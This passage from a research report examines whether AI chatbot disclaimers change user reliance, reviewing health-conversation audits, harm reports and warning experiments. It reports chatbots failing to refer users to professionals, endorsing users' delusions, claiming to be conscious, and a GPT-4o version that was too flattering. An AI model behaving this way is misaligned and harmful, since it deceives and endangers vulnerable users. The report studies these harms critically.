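Company and survey figures are less precise. OpenAI's count of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week does not distinguish questions about vitamins from questions about chest pain. The *JMIR Mental Health* survey relied on self-reports, and the FCA's April 2026 figures on AI recommendations cover what consumers said they would use rather than what they had used.

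None of these figures measures how many people went on to consult a doctor or an adviser. The donated histories contain only conversations with ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether its answers replaced professional care or prepared people for it.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had another language model rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers on a published scale. The model rated 21% to 26% of health conversations as high-risk, depending on the country, and 33% to 48% of those about symptoms or particular conditions. One of the researchers then read a sample of 400 conversations, including 128 rated high-risk. In 56 of those 128, ChatGPT had failed to refer the user to a professional or had played down how serious the problem was.

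The high-risk conversations therefore included many of the missing referrals that single-question audits rarely found. The findings are consistent because the 56 cases are 14% of the 400 conversations, and most health answers got good ratings. But real conversations are longer and messier than test questions. The high-risk rate rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The ratings measure risk, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone was hurt.

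The rating model also reassessed 5,657 conversations using what the users had revealed earlier, such as a chronic illness. It changed about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, because a plan that suits a healthy adult may be dangerous after surgery. A standard "not medical advice" line does not address this problem, since it is a general warning that doesn't tell users when an answer is wrong for them in particular.

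### How often users question an answer

Companies' terms often tell users to check the output. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how often users visibly do so in conversations on any subject. They used ShareChat, which contains conversations that users shared publicly, and WildChat, which contains conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to release. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

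A language model then classified the users' replies. *Checking* meant asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" *Challenging* meant saying the answer was wrong or proposing a correction. *Accepting* meant continuing without doing either. The researchers excluded exchanges with nothing to check or no real response to the answer, which left 368,644. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these, a rate Biswas and Lin call scrutiny. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

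The 28.7% does not measure how often people verified answers, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system again, and a user who looked the answer up elsewhere and was satisfied would count as accepting it. The method also leaves out the final answer in each conversation, because no message follows it, and that may be the answer a person acts on. The topic categories are broad, and none is specifically for health or money.

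Users also questioned answers more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing. This makes sense, because a programmer quickly finds out that code does not run, whereas a patient may not find out for weeks that a diagnosis was wrong.

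When an answer stated a limit or caution, the odds that users checked it rather than accepted it were about 1.5 times as high as when it did not, and the odds that they challenged it rather than accepted it were about 1.7 times as high. Disclaimers may make people more careful, but models may also add them mostly to answers on difficult or disputed subjects, which users would have questioned anyway.

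About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. A notice telling people to verify an answer is less useful if the answer gives them no source to check.

### The collection of 185 harm reports

The Human Line Project, a support group, runs a web form where people can report that AI has harmed their mental health or that of someone they know. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026, excluding duplicates and reports with too little detail. Of these, 95 came from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two clinicians coded each report.

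The clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, though their agreement on this was only moderate. In 50 of these, the chatbot had apparently endorsed the belief. The most common theme, found in 47, was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide. Most of the reports involved ChatGPT, and the most common reason for using a chatbot was companionship.

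People who believed that the AI was conscious knew that they were talking to an AI, so the notices that several US states require for companion chatbots would not directly correct the belief. In 28 of the 95 first-hand reports, the chatbot had claimed to be conscious.

These reports cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people. The people who contacted the group had already concluded that a chatbot was to blame, and those with no problems had no reason to write. Many people who were harmed may never have heard of the group. The finding that 55% had delusions therefore applies to the reports, not to chatbot users in general. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by early 2026. The researchers could not verify any diagnosis, and 52 of the 95 people who wrote about themselves mentioned an existing psychiatric condition. Some of them might have become ill without a chatbot.

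The timing is also ambiguous. Most of the reported harm began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it admitted was too flattering. But the form opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent events. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early safety signal and warn against using them to estimate prevalence or show causation. Two of the researchers have received funding from OpenAI for unrelated work, and another runs the support group.

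The reports also cannot show that a disclaimer failed. The form for relatives and friends did not ask whether the person had seen a warning. Even if everyone in the collection had seen one, it would not include the people the warning had protected, because they would have had no harm to report. Without this information, a company cannot cite the small number of reports as proof that its warnings work.

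The collection is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Many of the reports describe a chatbot agreeing with a user over months, which a disclaimer about factual errors was not meant to prevent.

### Known use and intended use

The figures show a mismatch between what companies say chatbots are for and how people use them, but its size depends on what counts as medical use. In the donated ChatGPT histories, questions about symptoms and particular conditions made up roughly a third of health conversations, or about 2% to 3% of all conversations. Some of these questions, such as what a test result means, fit OpenAI's stated purpose, while others come close to the diagnosis and treatment that OpenAI disclaims. The categories do not separate the two. Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's use represents a very large number of people.

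How people use a product does not by itself determine its intended use in law. Health made up only 7.7% of the donated conversations, far below the near-exclusive use that the D.C. Circuit required in the cigarette case.

There is also a practical reason not to let use decide whether a chatbot is a medical device. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* concludes that existing general-purpose models would probably not meet device regulations, which in Europe require proof of safety and controlled updates. If public use were enough, a general chatbot could become unlawful just because many people asked it about their symptoms.

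The argument for regulation is stronger when it relies on what the company has built, such as ChatGPT Health's connection to medical records. The Petrie-Flom Center commentary argues that ChatGPT Health's intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should be required to intervene.

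## Experiments on whether disclaimers change reliance

Testing whether a warning changes behaviour requires showing two groups the same answer and warning only one. A few teams have done this with chatbots or simulated AI advice. Most found that a general warning made little difference, but one found that it helped on one of two tasks.

### Noticing, doubting, checking and acting

A warning can prevent a mistake only if the user notices it, doubts the answer, checks it, and then acts on what the check shows. In their review of the research, Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, and distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. A person may doubt an answer but still follow it because checking is too much trouble, or may reject a correct answer without checking it.

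Their review lists 18 studies. All examine some form of reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning has no effect, the experiment usually can't show why. People may not have seen the warning, or they may have seen and believed it but had no practical way to check the AI's output.

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means ignoring correct output. A warning that makes people reject all output reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, so an experiment has to include both correct and incorrect output to show whether the warning helped.

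When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 400 sweets. A chatbot answers 800, and the person changes their guess to 500. The weight of advice is (500 − 400) ÷ (800 − 400) = 0.25, so they moved a quarter of the way towards the chatbot's answer. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

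The score does not measure whether the person was right to change their estimate. If the jar holds 780 sweets, they relied too little on the chatbot, but if it holds 380, any move towards 800 was a mistake.

### Medical students and "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. One group also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The students could then change their diagnosis.

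Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. Because they had only two diagnoses to choose from, the average weight of advice is the share of cases in which they switched. It was 0.15, half the average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking.

The researchers suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credit that a warning could not lower it much further. That is plausible, but the title is stronger than the data support. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59. With a starting rate of 15.3%, that is consistent with anything from a drop in switching to about 8% to a rise to about 32%.

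A small experiment can easily miss an effect that would matter a great deal if it held for millions of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in switching from 15% to 10%, researchers would need roughly 680 independent decisions in each group. Kıyak and colleagues had 558 in total, three from each student, so the decisions were not fully independent.

The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. The experiment therefore measured how readily students took advice, not whether they relied on it too much.

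Other medical students have been easier to mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novices, in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. Experienced doctors can be misled as well. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. Those given a version with deliberate errors did significantly worse. The course was a much stronger warning than a one-line disclaimer, although the trial had no untrained group to show how much the course helped.

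### A plain disclaimer and a longer explanation

A warning might work better if it explained why AI systems make mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings with and without such an explanation in the first of two experiments, with 603 US adults in six groups. The researchers used ChatGPT to produce a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone.

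One group read the article and then ChatGPT's standard disclaimer. Another first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems learn from biased human data and sometimes produce false claims. Afterwards everyone rated how much they trusted AI-generated information in general. To measure the article's influence, the researchers also asked participants how much they agreed with statements that reflected its argument.

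The explanation lowered general trust in AI, but people who read it were still influenced by the article about as much as people who had read no warning. The plain disclaimer had no significant effect on either measure. For the article's influence, the results were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one, which makes this null result more informative than the one from the medical students. For general trust, the ratio was only about 1.6, too low to show whether the disclaimer had an effect.

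The second experiment, with 620 people, dropped the plain disclaimer and added a correction after the article. The correction summarised criticisms of the theory and included a notice that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. It reduced the article's influence. When readers also got a longer explanation before the article, no detectable influence remained. The explanation alone again had no significant effect, although it came fairly close (p = 0.07).

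Unlike a chatbot's disclaimer, the correction told people that this particular article was misleading. A company could add such a note to a wrong answer only if it knew the answer was wrong, and then it would do better to fix the answer. Spearing and colleagues also measured agreement with economic opinions, which is quite different from acting on medical or financial advice.

### The disclaimer that helped on one task

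In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report the most favourable evidence for disclaimers. They recruited 400 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice generated with GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again.

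The researchers presented the advice in four ways. One group saw it plain. Another saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with the model's lower-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. The last group got reasoning that implied the answer without stating it.

For the logic questions, the table shows how often people switched to the chatbot's answer when it differed from their own. The last column divides the first rate by the second, so a higher figure means people were better at telling good advice from bad.

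| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). The other two methods cut overreliance by at least as much, but people who saw them also seemed to follow correct advice less often. The disclaimer was also the only method under which people gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following correct advice.

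This result favours a cheap, static disclaimer, but it is fragile. Bo and colleagues report 36 comparisons between an intervention and plain advice, enough for chance alone to produce about two p-values below 0.05. The disclaimer group's final answers were not significantly more accurate than the plain-advice group's.

With the jars, however, the disclaimer lowered the weight of advice, so people relied less on the chatbot, but they did not become significantly better at separating helpful advice from unhelpful advice. The measure can also produce extreme values when the advice is close to someone's first guess. One participant went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gave a weight of −69.3. The researchers excluded such values.

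The disclaimer told people to verify the answer, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. The experiment could therefore show whether the warning made people think harder, but not whether it would lead anyone to check a textbook or ask a doctor. The stakes were also low, with an average bonus of seven cents. But people had to answer on their own first, which probably made them more careful than someone who just asks a chatbot. Bo and colleagues also cite an earlier classroom study in which disclaimers reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance.

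### Telling people to distrust the system

A company could go further than a disclaimer and tell users directly to be sceptical. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested such an instruction in four small experiments with 131 people in total. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did this once alone and again on another day with suggestions from a pretend AI system. The suggestions were right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, before returning to 90%.

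The researchers told everyone that the system was good but made some errors. They also told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, adding that human intuition is a useful guide to possible errors.

The instruction hardly changed behaviour. Cautioned participants accepted 44% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 46% in the other group, and both groups accepted between 85% and 86% of the correct ones. On a measure of how well people told the two categories apart, the cautioned group gained slightly less from correct suggestions.

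Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, showed the expected benefit. Results from the online version of the same task tended in the opposite direction. Each experiment had about 33 people split between two groups, so chance could easily have produced both patterns.

People noticed when the suggestions got worse, though not after the first drop. Their reported distrust rose and their trust fell, and neither recovered when the system's accuracy did. Yet they went back to using the suggestions as successfully as before, so a survey of their trust would have been a misleading measure of their reliance.

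Peters and Scharlau contrast their instruction, which participants received only before they started, with the disclaimer in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, the 2024 classroom study by Bo, Kumar and colleagues. Learners saw that disclaimer throughout the interaction, and it reduced overreliance. Peters and Scharlau also cite a study in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change users' attitudes to what the chatbot told them. The disclaimer that helped on the LSAT questions also appeared with every piece of advice. Timing is a reasonable explanation for the difference, but testing it would require showing the same warning once to some people and repeatedly to others.

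### Fifteen medical answers

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. The answers varied in accuracy and in how confident they sounded, and seven carried a disclaimer.

Accuracy mattered most, with people rating their trust in inaccurate answers about two points lower on a seven-point scale than in accurate ones. But that average depends on how obvious the errors were. Only 11% accepted an answer claiming that heartburn is never dangerous, while 36% accepted one that blamed a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration. People were therefore most likely to accept wrong answers that sounded sensible, which is where a warning would be most useful.

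The disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. For answers with a disclaimer, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would.

However, the design makes it very difficult to compare answers with and without disclaimers. Six of the seven disclaimers accompanied accurate advice, while half of the answers without a disclaimer were inaccurate. People are more likely to want a second opinion on bad advice, so this imbalance would make disclaimers look less effective than they are. The wording also varied, and everyone saw the conversations in the same order.

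One of the reported figures must also be wrong. Denecke and Gabarron give 41% as the lowest share of people wanting a second opinion when there was no disclaimer, but they also report that neutral answers never exceeded 21% and disagreement never exceeded 16%, which would put the lowest share above 60%. They describe their findings as exploratory, and that description applies more to the findings about disclaimers than to those about accuracy.

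### Why a general warning might fail

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. This summary is fair, but it makes the record look slightly worse than it is because their discussion omits the disclaimer's success on the LSAT questions. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the pattern, and the data support some better than others.

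Habituation means that people stop noticing a warning because they have seen it many times. There is good evidence for it in computer security. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, showed people permission warnings on their phones over three weeks. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

None of the chatbot experiments lasted long enough to show such a decline. Participants in the LSAT and jar experiment saw the disclaimer at most four times. Habituation could still explain some of the null results, because people who had used ChatGPT may have learned to ignore its standard warning beforehand. That warning failed in the experiments with the medical students and the economics article, while a disclaimer with less familiar wording helped on the LSAT questions. This pattern is consistent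 with habituation, but the tasks also differed, and none of the three teams tested the effect of earlier exposure.

Some users may also take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. In the exploratory survey *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages on finance, medicine and AI. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. This reaction is plausible, but a few comments do not show how common it is.

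The larger experiments do not support the honesty explanation. Spearing and colleagues found no significant change in trust after the plain disclaimer. In the LSAT and jar experiment, people who saw advice without a disclaimer rated it as more accurate and helpful, on average, than people who saw it with one, the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

Todkar also reports evidence that people overlook banners, but it consists of a difference of 0.01 on a five-point scale. When asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, people gave an average of 3.11 if a banner appeared above a passage on AI and 3.12 if there was no disclaimer. Across all subjects, the average without a disclaimer was also 3.12. Since people reported being influenced by a disclaimer that did not exist, their answers are not a reliable guide to whether they noticed a real one. A better experiment would track their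 eyes or ask them afterwards what the disclaimer said.

The most convincing explanation is probably the effort of checking, though the evidence for it is indirect. A disclaimer tells people to verify an answer but doesn't make verifying it easier. Biswas and Lin found that very few chatbot answers in real conversations contain a web address. In the LSAT and jar experiment, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who saw the advice without it, so if the warning made them more careful, it wasn't by making them study the advice for much longer.

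### Reminders that a companion is not human

A notice can change behaviour a great deal when it gives people new information. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as a proficient worker, but when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

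Several US states now require companion chatbots to give a similar notice, but users of companion apps generally already know they are talking to software. Experiments on emotional conversations suggest that knowing this changes some reactions but not others. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) told 98 people that their conversation partner was either a chatbot or a person, and had them talk about either their feelings or plain facts. Talking about feelings helped people more than talking about facts, and the benefit was similar whichever partner they thought they had.

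Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. A label can therefore make a message less comforting. Neither experiment tested whether repeated reminders reduce dependence, isolation or self-harm, the harms that worried legislators.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in a 2026 opinion article that reminders may distress isolated people by telling them that their only confidant is not real. Their argument is a good reason to run a trial before assuming that reminders are harmless. Reminders may be more useful for children, or for adults who have begun to believe that a character is a person, but those groups are the hardest to study ethically.

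### Dietary supplements as a precedent

A 1994 US law requires a very similar disclaimer on dietary supplements. It lets makers claim that a supplement supports a function of the body without FDA approval of the claim, but the label must then state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". Many wellness apps have borrowed the second half almost word for word.

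In a 2015 *Health Affairs* review of the research, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*, Kesselheim and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in the title.

The D.C. Circuit was optimistic about disclaimers in *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), holding that the FDA could not reject health claims for supplements as misleading without considering whether a disclaimer would correct them. The FDA later tested disclaimers meant to convey different strengths of scientific evidence and found that consumers had trouble telling the levels apart. The court had assumed that the effect of a disclaimer could be predicted by reasoning, but the tests showed that it depended on what readers understood.

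The comparison with chatbots has limits. A supplement label carries the same few claims for every buyer, whereas a chatbot answers the question someone has just asked, which may make its answer more persuasive. But a chatbot, unlike a label, can also place a specific warning next to a risky answer.

### Cues that seem to work better

The more promising measures give people something specific to doubt or an easier way to check an answer. An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in a review by Blanchard and colleagues, tested three features of chatbot answers separately. Explanations, which can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test, increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources, which give doubtful readers a way to check, reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did visible inconsistencies within an answer.

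According to the same review, describing a system's typical errors also helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three areas. A health chatbot might, for example, tell users that it often misjudges rashes from photographs. Such a notice would be much more expensive than "AI can make mistakes" because the maker would first have to measure the product's errors.

Another option is to word particular answers as uncertain. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions using an AI search tool. Answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Such phrases help only if they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong; otherwise they are no more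 informative than a general disclaimer.

Interrupting people at the moment of decision can also reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that did this, for instance by making people decide for themselves before seeing the AI system's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Companies that compete for users therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a small-print disclaimer to these designs.

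Interruptions also have drawbacks for users. When Bo and colleagues withheld the final figure from their advice on the jars, participants took nearly twice as long, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, as people who saw the plain advice. They were also less likely to use the advice when it would have helped, with the share who moved towards it at all falling from 91% to 67%. These drawbacks might be acceptable before someone changes a medicine or moves their savings, but not before they choose a recipe.

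### Larger trials and the questions they leave open

Two much larger studies from 2026 tested related questions, although neither included a disclaimer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

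On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. These people were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

A disclaimer would not have addressed much of what went wrong. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. A general warning might have made those users even less likely to use the chatbot's correct suggestion.

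A line such as "check important info" also depends on people being able to tell which information is important. Bean and colleagues describe two users who reported nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One model response recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. Neither user could have known from the answer alone that it needed checking.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice matched their expectations mattered about as much as the label, and sometimes more. People who were sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent. A line telling them to consult a doctor might therefore have less effect on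 some of the people who most need it.

The participants in that study judged advice to a fictional patient and did not act on it. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the source of the advice, so the results apply only to people who had noticed the label. Users of a real app may not notice it.

None of these experiments followed people who used a chatbot for their own health or finances over months. None measured whether a disclaimer prevented an injury or a financial loss, or compared its effect on the first day with its effect on the hundredth. The evidence on finance is especially thin. Todkar's survey included finance passages with a "not financial advice" line, but participants invested no money. The results for the logic questions and the jars also differed enough that one cannot assume a warning that works for one subject will work for another.

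Longer trials are possible. In a 2025 randomised study by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, with groups assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Researchers could use the same design to show some people a general disclaimer, some a specific warning and some none, then record whether they opened a source, contacted a doctor or changed their minds. They would need far more than 186 participants to detect a modest effect, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit enough.
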